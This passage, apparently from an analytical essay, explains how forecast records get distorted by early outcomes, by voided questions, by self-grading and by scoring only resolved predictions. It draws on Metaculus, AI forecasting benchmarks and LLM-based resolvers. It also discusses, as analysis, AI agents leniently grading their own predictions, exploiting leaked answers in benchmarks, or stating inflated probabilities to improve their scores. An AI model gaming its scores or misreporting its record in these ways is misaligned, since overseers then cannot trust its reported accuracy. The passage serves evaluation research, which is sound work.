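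Outcomes can go unchecked for a long time. Charles Dillon's *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions*, a study of AI questions on the forecasting website Metaculus, opens with a note that the person who wrote many of the overdue questions had promised to resolve up to 40 of them within weeks. According to a second note, added 18 months later, this did not happen.

### Why early outcomes are mostly "yes"

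Some events, such as elections, have a fixed date, and nobody learns the outcome before then. Others can happen at any time. Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, sorted 2,005 yes-or-no Metaculus questions by hand. They found 775 with a fixed date, 798 that could come true early but not fail early, and 197 that could fail early but not come true early. The remaining 235 could either come true or fail early, or were unclear. A forecast that a ceasefire will hold until March can fail early but not come true early, since a breakdown settles it at once. But questions that can come true early but not fail early are about four times as common, so on a platform like Metaculus, early outcomes mostly push the observed frequency up.

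In a hypothetical example, a perfectly calibrated agent makes 100 forecasts on July 1, each giving a 30% chance that some event will happen within a year. It makes another 100 like them on the following January 1. If the risk of each event is constant through the year, the chance that an event doesn't happen in the first six months is √0.7 ≈ 0.84, so about 16 of each 100 happen in that time.

When the operator scores the record the next July, all the older forecasts are due, and 30 of them came true while 70 did not. Of the newer ones, 16 have come true and none has failed.

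| Forecasts scored | True | False | Observed frequency | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All resolved by July | 46 | 70 | 40% | 0.249 |
| Only those already due | 30 | 70 | 30% | 0.210 |
| All 200, once the newer ones are due | 60 | 140 | 30% | 0.210 |

The calibrated agent looks underconfident by 10 points, and its Brier score is barely better than the 0.25 it would get by saying 50% every time. An agent that had said 40% for the same events would be overconfident by 10 points but would look perfectly calibrated.

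The bias is largest in young records. If the agent keeps making such forecasts at a steady pace, every prediction that resolves in the first year is true. The observed frequency is about 40% after two years and still about 33% after five, because some forecasts are always pending, and these can only add a "yes" before their deadlines.

Lehmann calls this the surprisingly-early bias and shows it with a simulated forecaster who knows the exact chance of every event. The simulation draws 100,000 random events, gives each a random deadline, and has the forecaster state the true probability that the event will happen by then. Lehmann then measures calibration at ten points in time, using only the outcomes known at each. At the first nine, events appear to happen more often than the forecaster said, so perfect forecasts look too low. The error disappears only at the tenth, when every deadline has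 passed.

The same bias appears in real data, on a smaller scale. Lehmann collected 435,259 forecasts on 2,018 Metaculus events that had resolved by August 2024. Only 35 of the events, or 1.7%, had scheduled dates after that. One was the Taliban capturing the presidential palace in Kabul, which had a deadline of September 2026 but happened in 2021. Including those 35 events raised the observed frequency at a given forecast by 1.47 percentage points.

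As Lehmann notes, the shift could only have been upward, so its statistical significance is not very informative. Its size is about what you'd expect. If 30% of the other events happened, adding 35 that all did would raise the overall frequency by 1.2 points. The effect is this small because most Metaculus forecasts are short-term, with a median horizon of 118 days in the data that Hoga and Lehmann used.

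With longer deadlines, the bias can reverse a conclusion. Dillon looked at 41 Metaculus questions asking when some AI milestone would be reached. Most had distant expected dates, so the ones that had already resolved were bound to be mostly early. Six of the seven resolved questions were, which on its own would suggest that forecasters underestimated AI progress. The full set of 41 suggests that, if anything, they expected too much. They had given 11 questions at least a 25% chance of resolving by then, and their forecasts implied at least about six resolutions, but only four of the 11 had resolved. The sample is tiny, though, and one of the unresolved questions perhaps should have counted as resolved.

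Early outcomes can also hide a real bias in the opposite direction. Hoga and Lehmann used only events that were certain to have been settled by the time they collected the data. Of the events that forecasters gave a 25% chance, those with a fixed date happened 23.2% of the time, and those that could come true early happened 17.1% of the time. Forecasters thus gave the second group probabilities that were too high, which Hoga and Lehmann attribute to the prospect of earlier rewards. If the data had included every resolved event, the early "yes" outcomes would have raised the 17.1% and made these forecasts look better.

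### When early settlement gives away the answer

People who test AI forecasters often use old questions whose answers they already know. This saves waiting, but the choice of questions can reveal the answers. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 2021 question on whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026. If a tester asks the question in 2025 and can already grade it, the answer must be "no", and a model that knows the test date can work this out without knowing anything about her health.

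Paleka and colleagues looked in existing benchmarks for questions that had settled before their deadlines. Such questions made up at least 3.8% of a 2024 dataset by Danny Halawi and colleagues, which was built from questions that resolved between June 2023 and January 2024. One was whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. In a 2025 benchmark by Zhengwei Tao and colleagues, the figure was at least 10%. Paleka and colleagues have no proof that any model exploited the clue, and if all models did so equally, their ranking wouldn't change.

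Researchers still select questions by whether they have resolved. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares language models with human forecasters on 568 Metaculus questions that resolved between 2019 and 2025. Its listed criteria require an unambiguous answer, at least 20 forecasters and a community prediction, but not that the question's scheduled date has passed. A few early "yes" outcomes among 568 questions might make little difference, but researchers could check for them simply by comparing each question's resolution date with its scheduled date.

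### Scoring only what is due

The remedy is to score a prediction only once its deadline has passed, whatever its outcome. Let $d_i$ be 1 if the deadline of prediction $i$ is on or before the scoring date and 0 if it is later. If every due prediction has an outcome, the score is

$$B_{\text{due}} = \frac{\sum_i d_i\,(p_i-y_i)^2}{\sum_i d_i}$$

This rule removes more data than the resolved-only score does. In the example, the operator has 116 known outcomes and discards 16 of them, and the observed frequency falls from 40% to the correct 30%. The rule selects predictions by their dates alone, so a prediction that comes true is no more likely to be included than one that fails. For benchmarks, Paleka and colleagues likewise recommend including a question only if the tester could have checked every possible answer by the time of the test. Metaculus already corrects for early outcomes in its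 public track record, according to Lehmann.

The rule has to apply to early failures too. If a ceasefire collapses in January, a forecast that it would hold until March stays out of the score until March. The operator should also fix the scoring date in advance, because publishing just after a run of good results would again let outcomes affect which forecasts are scored. A "yes" is often recorded sooner than a "no", so it helps to wait a few weeks after each deadline before scoring.

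A due-date rule deals only with pending predictions. Predictions that are past their deadline but have no outcome are still missing, and dropping them can distort the score in all the ways described earlier. They should be measured as a share of due predictions, since pending ones could not have resolved as "no" yet.

The score also covers only the forecasts that are due, and in a young record these are mostly short-term. *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons* examines 47,548 forecasts from the website PredictionBook and 798 Metaculus questions. On both sites, people overestimated the chance of "yes", and more so the further ahead they were looking. If an agent has the same tendency, its due-date score will be accurate for the short forecasts it covers but will overstate how well calibrated the pending long ones are. Publishing separate scores for short and long forecasts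 would at least show the difference.

Some forecasts take decades to resolve. In 2008 the US Geological Survey published the chances of large earthquakes in parts of California over the following 30 years. In 2019 an earthquake of magnitude 7.1 struck near Ridgecrest, in an area where the survey had given less than a 10% chance of one above 6.7. The forecasts seem too low if we look only at the earthquakes that have happened, and Lehmann sees no alternative to waiting until 2038 to evaluate them fully.

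### Forecasts spread over time

An operator does not have to wait for the deadline to score a forecast if the forecaster says how the risk is spread over the period. Let $F(t)$ be the stated probability that the event happens within time $t$ of the forecast. Once time $c$ has passed, the operator can compare $F(c)$ with whether the event has happened. If the Geological Survey had given a probability for each year, anyone could now score its forecasts up to the present.

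If the forecaster gave only a single probability $p$ for a period of length $h$, the operator can assume that the risk was constant:

$$F(t) = 1-(1-p)^{t/h}$$

For the 100 newer forecasts in the example, this turns 30% within a year into 16.3% within six months. By then 16 of the events have happened and 84 have not, so the agent correctly looks calibrated. But the assumption will be badly wrong for some events. If an agent gives a 30% chance that parliament will pass a law this year, and the vote is in November, the chance of passage by June is close to zero. Scoring the agent as if it had said 16% would make it look overconfident. It's much better to ask the agent how its probability is spread over time when it makes the forecast.

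A simple way to do this is to replace one long-range question with several shorter-range ones, such as whether the event will have happened by March, June, September and December. Hoga and Lehmann think fixed dates are the best choice for most purposes because they are simple, although a few dates carry less information than a full curve. The four answers all concern the same event, so they shouldn't count as four independent tests.

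### Partial scores for pending forecasts

A pending forecast still provides some information, because we know the event hasn't happened yet. Similarly, if a patient is still alive when a survival study ends, researchers know only that the patient survived at least as long as they were observed. Statisticians call this censoring, and it also occurs when a step limit cuts off an agent's run.

One partial score uses logarithms. If $T$ is the time from the forecast to the event, and $f$ is the probability density that goes with $F$ (how much probability the forecast puts around each moment), then

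$$S = \begin{cases}-\log f(T) & \text{if the event has happened by } c\\ -\log\,(1-F(c)) & \text{if it has not}\end{cases}$$

Lower scores are better. If the risk is spread evenly over the year, the agent's 30% forecasts in the newer batch of 100 average 0.33 after six months. An agent that had said 60% for the same events would have averaged 0.43, so the better forecaster already has the lower score six months before any deadline. Rindt, Hu and colleagues (2021) prove in *Survival Regression with Proper Scoring Rules and Monotonic Neural Networks* that this score is proper, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they believe. The proof assumes that, given the recorded features of the case, the time when observation stops is independent of the time when the event would happen.

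Another option applies the Brier score at every possible deadline up to the present and adds up the results:

$$\int_0^{c}\big(F(s)-\mathbf{1}\{T\le s\}\big)^2\,ds$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}\{T\le s\}$ is 1 if the event has happened by time $s$ and 0 otherwise. The integral stops at $c$ for every forecast. Rindt and colleagues examined an earlier version that stopped at $c$ for events that hadn't happened but kept counting errors after $c$ for events that had. With a fixed cut-off, a forecaster gets the best score on that version by claiming that the event is certain to happen by $c$. In one of their examples, where lower scores are better, a false forecast scored 1.6 and the true one scored 3.9.

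Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data*, derive such scores from one principle: cut the forecast off at the same point as the observation, then apply an ordinary proper score to what is left. No method of this kind can judge the part of a forecast that lies beyond the observation. As they point out, two years of follow-up can't test a five-year probability without some assumption about the other three years. (The benchmark ForecastBench instead scores unresolved questions provisionally, against the forecasts of a human crowd.)

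### Weighting by the chance of being observed

It's also possible to keep the early outcomes and correct for their overrepresentation. The idea is to give each known outcome a weight of one over its chance of being observed, so that outcomes the record tends to miss count for more. Erika Graf and colleagues introduced this version of the Brier score for medical data in 1999. Kvamme and Borgan (2019), in *The Brier Score under Administrative Censoring*, set out the formula. For forecasts that all cover a period of length $h$, it becomes

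$$B_{\text{weighted}} = \frac{1}{N}\left[\sum_{\text{true by } h}\frac{(1-p_i)^2}{G(T_i)}+\sum_{\text{false at } h}\frac{p_i^2}{G(h)}\right]$$

where $G(t)$ is the chance that a forecast has been under observation for at least time $t$. Pending forecasts have no term of their own, but they still count in $N$.

In the example, all 200 forecasts have been under observation for at least six months, and half of them for a full year. So $G$ is 1 for the first six months and ½ after that. The 32 events that happened within six months of their forecasts get a weight of 1. The 14 that happened in the next six months, all among the older forecasts, get a weight of 2, as do the 70 older forecasts whose events didn't happen within the year. The weighted totals are 32 + 28 = 60 true and 140 false, which gives the correct frequency of 30% and a Brier score of 0.21.

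This works because the older forecasts are a fair guide to how the newer ones will resolve in their second six months. If the agent had switched to harder questions in January, the weights would be wrong.

### Where weighting fails

Kvamme and Borgan show that trying to make the weights more precise can undo the correction if each forecast's own chance of being observed is estimated from features such as its topic and date. The date determines exactly how long a forecast has been under observation, which is six months for the January forecasts. Each known outcome was therefore certain to be observed, so its weight is 1, and the pending forecasts contribute nothing. In the example, that leaves 46 true and 70 false outcomes, and the observed frequency is back at 40%.

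A score with this fault rewards bad forecasts. In a simulation with known true probabilities, Kvamme and Borgan trained a model after dropping every case whose observation had ended too soon. The model could infer the cut-off dates from its inputs and learned to predict that the event was almost certain for any date after the cut-off. The weighted Brier score ranked this model above the true probabilities, even when every case had the same weight. When the cut-off dates were hard to infer, the score with estimated weights ranked the models correctly.

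Their alternative, the administrative Brier score, drops each case from the evaluation after its cut-off date, whether or not the event has happened. This is the due-date rule, and in the same simulation it ranked the true probabilities first. On data from a music-streaming service, where the task was to predict when customers would cancel, the usual weighted score favoured a model trained only on customers with known outcomes, but the administrative score reversed that ranking.

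Leaving the features out of the weights is also risky. Rindt and colleagues show that the usual weighted score, which gives all cases the same $G$, can rate a false forecast above the true one if some kinds of case stay under observation longer than others. In their example, where lower is better, the false forecast scored 0.204 and the true one 0.220. The analyst has to choose which features to use, and the choice can change the result. There is little reason to take this risk for a prediction record with known dates. Jonkers and colleagues note that the partial scores need no weights when the design fixes the cut-off.

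Weights are more useful when observation stops at unpredictable times, but then the reason it stops matters. An operator may stop following a forecast because the event has begun to look unlikely. In medicine, patients with high-grade tumours may both drop out and relapse sooner. If the record doesn't include tumour grade, the weights treat these patients like everyone who stayed. Lillelund, Qi and Greiner (2025) simulated this problem in *Overcoming Dependent Censoring in the Evaluation of Survival Models*. With about half the outcomes cut off, the error of the weighted Brier score grew as the link between dropping out and relapsing became stronger. When the link was held fixed, the error grew rapidly once more than about 80% of outcomes were missing.

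One proposed score models the link explicitly. On 12 datasets with simulated event times based on real ones, it reduced the average error by 12% to 16% compared with a score that uses the usual weights. But it was often worse at picking out the best models. On one set of hospital records, the weighted score identified at least two of the best three models in 33 of 40 runs, and the new score did so in 13.

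The new score also depends on an assumption about how strong the link is. Observers can't determine this from the data, because in each case they see only the event or the end of observation, whichever comes first. Lillelund and colleagues therefore suggest repeating the calculation under several plausible assumptions and checking whether the comparison between models changes.

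## Who decides that an outcome is ambiguous or unmeasurable?

Anyone can check from the record whether a prediction is due, but a person or program has to judge whether its outcome is too unclear to score. The judge usually decides after the event, when it's often obvious how the forecast would have scored.

### Unknown and undefined outcomes

Some predictions have an outcome that nobody has found. The shipping line in the earlier example either restarted its route by June 30 or it didn't, even if no one ever checks. Its $y_i$ is 0 or 1, but the value is missing from the record.

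Other predictions have no $y_i$. If an agent gives a 70% chance that a new drug will "make a difference" to stroke care, research can't settle whether the prediction came true, because the phrase doesn't specify what would count as a difference. A conditional prediction also has no outcome if its condition isn't met. For example, an agent might give a 60% chance that the Senate will pass a bill if the House passes it first, and then the House votes the bill down.

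Unknown outcomes are missing data, and leaving them out can distort the score in all the ways described earlier. But leaving out the Senate forecast is correct. The agent estimated how likely the Senate was to pass the bill if the House passed it, so only bills that pass the House can test forecasts of this kind.

Whether an outcome is unknown or undefined can depend on the question's exact wording. In Bosse and colleagues' study, a human evaluator annulled three questions, one of which relied on data that was never collected because of a US government shutdown. Such a question has no outcome if it asks about an official figure, because no figure exists, but if it asks about whatever the agency would have counted, it has an outcome that nobody recorded.

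Real records often mix predictions that have no clear outcome with predictions whose outcome nobody checked. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) describes forecasts that staff at the foundation Open Philanthropy made about their own grants. By March 2022, 1,345 were ready to score. Staff had marked 743 as true or false and 115 as "not assessed", and had yet to score 487. "Not assessed" covered vague wording, failed premises and predictions that would have taken too long to check. A prediction that takes too long to check still has an outcome, so some of the 115 are missing data and some are not. Prieto had no systematic data on how common each reason was.

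### The case for voiding a question

Metaculus has separate rulings for unclear facts and unclear questions. It resolves a question as "ambiguous" when what happened is unclear, for example because news reports conflict or an expected data source has disappeared. It "annuls" a question when the facts are clear but the question isn't, or when events overturn one of the question's assumptions. It doesn't score forecasts in either case. In the earlier elevator example, everyone might agree on the facts and still disagree about whether Iran's leader had been "out of power", so Metaculus would probably annul the question. Before April 2023 the site used "ambiguous" for both, so its older data don't separate them.

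The best argument for voiding is fairness. Metaculus compares a question's resolution criteria to a legal contract, which sets out what forecasters are predicting and how the site will score them. Suppose two forecasters read the question about Iran's leader carefully. One thinks short interruptions count and says 40%, and the other thinks they don't and says 5%. Both may have given excellent forecasts for the question they had in mind. Whichever way a judge rules, one of them gets a worse score for reasons unrelated to forecasting skill. Averaging their forecasts wouldn't be very informative, because they were answering different questions.

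Platforms can instead let an arbiter choose an answer, which Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes as one of the two main ways of dealing with ambiguous questions. *Systematizing Epistemics*, an essay on resolving forecasts, argues that a question's intent should settle unclear wording. For example, if a named source stops publishing and recommends a successor, the judge should use the successor. Resolving questions by intent keeps more of them in the record, but it gives the judge more discretion when the result may already be visible. The essay therefore recommends naming the final decision-maker beforehand. On Metaculus, only administrators can resolve public questions, and Metaculus' *Question writing* tells authors not to reserve that power for themselves.

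That guide also has a rule against questions that would take an administrator more than about 15 minutes to resolve, unless they are important. Open Philanthropy's staff sometimes decided after a prediction had come due that it was too much work to resolve. Metaculus makes this decision before anyone forecasts, so the outcome can't influence it.

Voiding is a problem because the judge often knows which way the forecast was heading. Suppose the storm in the earlier football example stops the match in the 80th minute, when the team that the agent favoured is losing 3–0. The league annuls the match, so the question has no official outcome, and voiding it is fair to everyone who forecast it. But it also removes a forecast that was almost certain to fail from the agent's record. Over many forecasts, this will even out if storms are equally likely to stop matches that the favoured team is winning,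 but not if the losing side can get a match called off.

Metaculus warns about questions with no clear way to resolve as "no", which leaves "yes" and annulment as the only realistic results. Every scored prediction then comes true, just as when an operator drops expired predictions instead of counting them as false. Annulling such questions removes the bias only if the judge also annuls the ones that came true. In general, a reason for voiding a failed prediction is good if the same judge would have voided the prediction had it succeeded.

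### Why near misses attract more scrutiny

Few people reread the wording of a prediction that clearly came true. When a prediction narrowly fails, the forecaster has a reason to look for a loophole, and loose wording may well provide one. Failed predictions are then more likely to be dropped from the record, even if successful and failed predictions are equally likely to be badly worded.

Suppose that all the outcomes are known in the running example of 100 forecasts at 80%, of which 60 come true. Suppose also that 20 of the predictions are loosely worded, including 12 that come true and 8 that don't.

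| What the judge does | True | False | Observed frequency | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores all 100 | 60 | 40 | 60% | 0.280 |
| Voids all 20 loosely worded predictions | 48 | 32 | 60% | 0.280 |
| Voids only the 8 that failed | 60 | 32 | 65% | 0.249 |
| Counts the 8 that failed as true | 68 | 32 | 68% | 0.232 |

Voiding all 20 loosely worded predictions leaves the measured calibration unchanged, but voiding only the eight that failed cuts the apparent overconfidence from 20 points to 15. It also brings the Brier score slightly below the 0.25 that the agent would get by saying 50% every time. The judge could defend each of the eight rulings because the wording was loose, but the result is biased because nobody questioned the 12 successes.

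A judge who protects the forecaster removes events that didn't happen from the 80% forecasts and events that did happen from the 20% forecasts. This raises the observed frequency at the top of the scale and lowers it at the bottom, which hides overconfidence at both ends. A script that finds more "yes" outcomes than "no" outcomes instead raises the observed frequency at every stated probability.

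Metaculus requires a higher standard of evidence for problems with a question's criteria that are first raised after the question has closed, which discourages late searches for loopholes. An operator could go further and have someone review the wording of every prediction before its deadline, or without seeing the agent's probability, much as clinical trials use independent committees to classify outcomes.

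### When people grade themselves

The political scientist Philip Tetlock followed experts as events confirmed or contradicted their forecasts. *Theory-Driven Reasoning about Plausible Pasts and Probable Futures in World Politics* examines how far experts whose forecasts failed relied on "belief-system defenses". Well-known examples include claiming that the forecast's conditions never held, that the event nearly happened, or that it will still happen. An expert who says the conditions never held is in effect asking the judge to void the forecast. Tetlock's work makes it plausible that self-graders void too many of their misses, but it concerns explanations rather than scores, so it doesn't show how much this would change a published score.

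Both the futurist Ray Kurzweil and outside volunteers have graded predictions from his 1999 book. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*, Kurzweil reviewed 108 of them and rated 89 "entirely correct" by the end of 2009. He called another 13 essentially correct, for a success rate of 94%. Armstrong (2013), in *Assessing Kurzweil*, asked volunteers to grade 172 predictions and gave them a "cannot decide" option. Nine volunteers rated 42% true or weakly true and 46% false or weakly false, which leaves about 12% undecided. A separate group of volunteers rated 30% true and 57% false.

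Most of the gap between Kurzweil and the volunteers comes from predictions that the volunteers felt able to judge. Even if every "cannot decide" became "true", the first group's figure would be only 54% and the second's 43%. The volunteers may have caused some of the gap by reading vague predictions uncharitably or not knowing about recent technology. The two lists also divide the book into different numbers of predictions.

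Open Philanthropy's forecasters usually grade their own predictions too, because they know the grantees best. Prieto warns that they may settle ambiguous cases in their own favour, perhaps without noticing. A few such rulings could change measured calibration a lot where there are few forecasts. Of the eight predictions made with more than 90% confidence, five came true. If the forecasters had marked just two of the three failures "not assessed", the observed frequency would have been 83% instead of 63%.

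### How grading rules change one published record

The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of AI, ends each edition with predictions for the following year, which its authors later grade in public. They had graded 69 by 2026, with 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses. A partial is a prediction that pointed in the right direction but failed a specific condition, such as a threshold that some quantity approached but didn't cross. The success rate depends on what readers do with the partials:

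| Predictions made in | Hits | Partials | Misses | Full hits only | Half credit for partials | Partials dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018–2024 | 31 | 8 | 20 | 53% | 59% | 61% |
| 2025 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 20% | 45% | 40% |
| All years | 33 | 13 | 23 | 48% | 57% | 59% |

The State of AI Report publishes the 48% and the 57%. If partials are classed as ambiguous, a resolved-only score excludes them and comes to 59%. How partials are counted matters most for 2025, when they made up half of the ten predictions.

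By the report's own definition, every partial failed at least one condition. There is no matching category for predictions that only just succeeded, so a prediction that barely crossed its threshold is a full hit. Dropping the partials would therefore remove near misses and keep all the narrow successes. If the thresholds mean what they say, 48% is the right figure. (None of these figures measures calibration, because the grades don't compare outcomes with stated probabilities.)

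The authors grade their own predictions, so they warn readers to be suspicious of partials. They publish a reason for each verdict and never edit the original wording. They have also declined to excuse misses as early. In 2018 they predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the trade war between the US and China. They graded this a miss in 2019 and have not changed the grade, although chips were at the centre of US export controls by 2022.

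No published study appears to have measured whether AI agents void or regrade their own misses more often than their hits. In the nearest evidence, Kaddour and colleagues found that agents were overconfident when reviewing finished software repairs. This suggests agents can be lenient judges, but those agents were estimating success rather than interpreting the wording of predictions. The question matters in practice because Vyborov's seven agents look up the outcomes of their own predictions. A researcher could test it by having an agent and an outside judge grade the same predictions, hiding the probabilities from the judge, and comparing how often each voids hits and misses.

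### Automated resolvers

A separate program whose own predictions aren't being scored can decide the outcomes. Bosse and colleagues used three copies of an agent running on Gemini 3 Pro, one of them with a different prompt, to resolve 1,499 questions. The three disagreed on 131 questions, and another agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 decided those.

They estimate that about 96% of their questions are usable and that the system resolves about 95% correctly. Both figures come from 100 random questions that an expert forecaster resolved by hand. Based on the three annulments, an estimated 3.9% of questions need annulment, with a plausible range of 1.1% to 8.4%. The system's answer differed from the expert's on four questions, which gives an estimated error rate of 4.9%, with a range of 1.6% to 9.8%. The estimates are slightly above the observed 3% and 4% because the calculation initially assumes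 that all rates are equally likely. Two of the four errors were wrong answers, one in each direction. In the other two, the system answered a question that it should have annulled.

On their own, the Gemini agents would have annulled nothing, and all five annulments in the full set came from the tiebreaker. The agents tended to accept search snippets at face value without checking whether the question allowed that source. The system's annulment rate of 0.3%, compared with a historical rate of about 8% on Metaculus, therefore partly reflects bad questions it missed. The expert's 3% is a better guide to the questions' quality.

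The system also had trouble establishing that obscure events had not happened. One question was whether a US Treasury office would add at least five Venezuela-related names to a sanctions list, and the Gemini agents got it wrong. Searching the news isn't enough to answer it, because news outlets may not have reported the additions. A lack of coverage is good evidence that a high-profile event didn't happen, but a resolver that treats it as a "no" for database entries will make the observed frequency too low.

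The same company later screened these questions again for the BTF-2 benchmark, cutting the set from 1,499 to 1,417 (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*). It removed questions with mismatched dates, ambiguous criteria or a risk of incorrect resolution, and any whose answer someone could have known before the question was asked. Gemini 3 Pro's original forecasts have a Brier score of 0.138 on the smaller set, compared with 0.134 on the full one. If the recorded answers stayed the same, the removed questions had an average score of about 0.06, so they were much easier than the rest.

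Here, excluding questions made the forecaster look slightly worse. Removing questions with knowable answers would have that effect, since they are easy to get right. But the change in score reflects all the filters together, so we can't tell from it how removing the ambiguous questions alone affected the score. Using a shared set of questions at least prevents anyone from voiding different questions for different agents.

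### Wrong outcomes and missing outcomes

A resolver that has to answer every question leaves no gaps in the record, but some of its answers will be wrong. In the running example, counting every expired prediction as false marked 6 of the 60 true predictions as false and lowered the observed frequency from 60% to 54%. If the operator had dropped only those six instead, the frequency would have been 54 out of 94, or 57%. The wrong answers distort the frequency more because they stay in the denominator as failures.

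Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, give the general relationship. Let $q$ be the true frequency in a group of forecasts, $u$ the share of false predictions that the resolver marks true, and $v$ the share of true predictions that it marks false. Then the recorded frequency is

$$q_{\text{recorded}} = q(1-v) + (1-q)u$$

An analyst who knows $u$ and $v$ can work backwards:

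$$q = \frac{q_{\text{recorded}}-u}{1-u-v}$$

In the example, $u$ is 0 and $v$ is 0.1, so 0.54 divided by 0.9 gives back the correct 60%.

A resolver distorts measured calibration even if it misjudges true and false predictions at the same rate. If it gets 5% of each wrong, events that happen 95% of the time appear to happen 90.5% of the time, and events that happen 5% of the time appear to happen 9.5% of the time. Events that happen half the time are unaffected. A calibrated agent will therefore look overconfident when it makes forecasts near 0% or 100%. When true and false predictions resolve at different rates, missing outcomes have nearly the opposite effect, distorting the middle of the scale most and the ends least.

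Collecting more forecasts doesn't remove this error, and Hanada and Futami point out that a majority vote among several judges may not either. Judges who share a weakness will make the same mistakes. In Bosse and colleagues' system, the two Gemini agents with identical prompts disagreed on 70 questions, but each disagreed with the differently prompted agent on 100 or more. Some of the agreement between the identical pair may have come from their shared prompt.

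The correction also assumes that errors depend only on the true outcome, not on the forecast. An independent resolver that never sees the forecasts might meet this condition. An agent that grades itself probably won't, since it has more to lose from a miss at 95% than from a miss at 55%.

Somebody can follow up a blank outcome because it is counted as unresolved, but an outcome recorded incorrectly looks like any other. The only way to find it is to check a sample of the predictions marked as resolved.

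### A claim judged by a rule written beforehand

*How a Prediction Dies* (Lei and Lei, 2026) describes a case in which the claimant had very little room for judgment after the event. The case comes from AITRAP, a platform where language-model agents build a shared network of ideas across six subject areas. A "bridge" is an idea that builds on one from a different area. On October 19, 2026, a participant registered the claim that most bridges would keep coming from a single line of exploration, as five of the first nine had.

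The original wording didn't define a bridge, a line of exploration or the data that would decide the claim. Other agents challenged it three times, and the claimant revised the criterion until it could be applied mechanically. Under the final version, the claim would stand if at least 50% of bridges came from the named line in the first network snapshot with 20 or more bridges. If no such snapshot appeared by November 25, the claimant would automatically have to declare the claim refuted. This rule kept the claim from expiring unresolved, but a lack of data would have counted as a failure.

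To check the calculation, the criterion also required the program to classify the nine original bridges correctly before evaluating the claim. The program failed this check at first because of a bug that would have produced a result of 0 out of 79. After the bug was fixed, the count on October 25 was 9 out of 79, or 11.4%, below the required 50%.

The platform had changed its rewards on October 21, about two hours before the final version of the criterion, and the number of bridges then grew rapidly. A claimant looking for an excuse could have said that the new rewards overturned the claim's assumptions. Lei and Lei suggest the change as a possible explanation for the result, but it does not affect their verdict.

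This single case doesn't show that agents generally accept that their predictions have failed. At 11.4%, the claim wasn't close to succeeding, so arguing over the wording would have gained little. The claimant had also seen some of the data before settling the criterion, though the platform's permanent log shows that the final version was in place 3.4 days before the deciding snapshot. And the claim had no probability attached, so its failure can't be used to measure calibration.

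The claimant published the refutation and gave up the stake attached to the claim. But AITRAP had no status for a refuted claim, and its server rejected the attempt to enter one, so the claimant had to file the claim as "not submitted". Anyone who scored the platform's claims by their official status would have left out this failure.

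## What does scoring only resolved predictions reward?

A judge who voids failed predictions changes an agent's record after the events, but the agent can also shape its record beforehand through the probabilities it states and the predictions it chooses to make. When only resolved predictions are scored, the best probability for the agent to state is often not the one it believes.

### The best forecast under a resolved-only score

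A scoring rule is strictly proper if stating any probability other than the one you believe gives a worse expected score. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, give a short proof that the Brier score is strictly proper. If an event has probability $q$ and the agent states $p$, the expected score is

$$q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2=(p-q)^2+q(1-q)$$

The last term doesn't depend on $p$, and the squared term is zero only when $p=q$.

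This proof assumes that the forecast counts whatever happens. Let $a$ again be the chance that a true prediction resolves and $b$ the chance that a false one does. The forecast's expected contribution to the total is then

$$qa(1-p)^2+(1-q)b\,p^2=f\left[(p-q^*)^2+q^*(1-q^*)\right]$$

where $f=qa+(1-q)b$ is the overall chance of resolving, and $q^*=qa/f$ is the probability of the event given that the prediction resolves. The agent now does best by stating $q^*$. Dividing by the number of resolved predictions makes no difference, because $p$ doesn't affect how many resolve.

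In the running example, events happen 60% of the time, and predictions resolve 90% of the time when true and 40% of the time when false. So $q^*$ is 0.54/0.70, or about 77%.

| Stated probability | Expected Brier score, resolved only | Expected Brier score, all predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.206 | 0.240 |
| 77% | 0.176 | 0.269 |
| 80% | 0.177 | 0.280 |

An agent that knows the true figure is 60% improves its published score by saying 77%, but this makes its forecasts less accurate. The overconfident agent that says 80% already has a published score close to the best possible.

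Switching to another proper score doesn't help. Hoga and Lehmann rely on a general result that Dennis Lindley published in 1982. If a strictly proper score counts for more under one outcome than under the other, stating the true probability is no longer the best choice. Excluding unresolved predictions weights the score in this way when one outcome is more likely to resolve than the other.

### De Finetti's called-off bet

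The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti worked out what a forecast means when some outcomes don't count. He identified a person's degree of belief with the price they consider fair for a bet, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* explains. *Discovering Early de Finetti's Writings on Trivalent Theory of Conditionals* (Baratgin, 2021) translates a 1932 lecture in which he discusses a football bet that becomes void if the match is a draw. He says that someone who backs team A is betting only that A will win if either team does.

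Gilio and Sanfilippo (2023), in *Subjective probability, trivalent logics and compound conditionals*, set out the price of such a bet. A ticket costs $x$. It pays 1 if the condition $H$ holds and the event $A$ happens, and nothing if $H$ holds and $A$ doesn't happen. If $H$ fails, the buyer gets $x$ back. At a fair price, the ticket costs what it pays on average:

$$x=\Pr(A\text{ and }H)+x\,(1-\Pr(H))\quad\Rightarrow\quad x=\frac{\Pr(A\text{ and }H)}{\Pr(H)}=\Pr(A\mid H)$$

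Suppose a ticket pays $1 if team A wins and is refunded if the match is a draw. If team A has a 45% chance of winning, a 30% chance of losing and a 25% chance of drawing, the ticket should cost 45/75 of a dollar, or 60 cents. Someone who knows the refund rule would understand that 60% is team A's chance of winning if the match isn't a draw, which is higher than its overall chance of winning.

De Finetti also described a second way to define probability, using a squared penalty instead of a bet. For a conditional forecast, the penalty counts only when the condition holds. The resolved-only Brier score has this form, with "this prediction resolves" as the condition. In the running example, 77 cents is the fair price of a ticket that refunds the buyer if the prediction never resolves. (If the operator counted unresolved predictions as false, the best answer would be 54%.)

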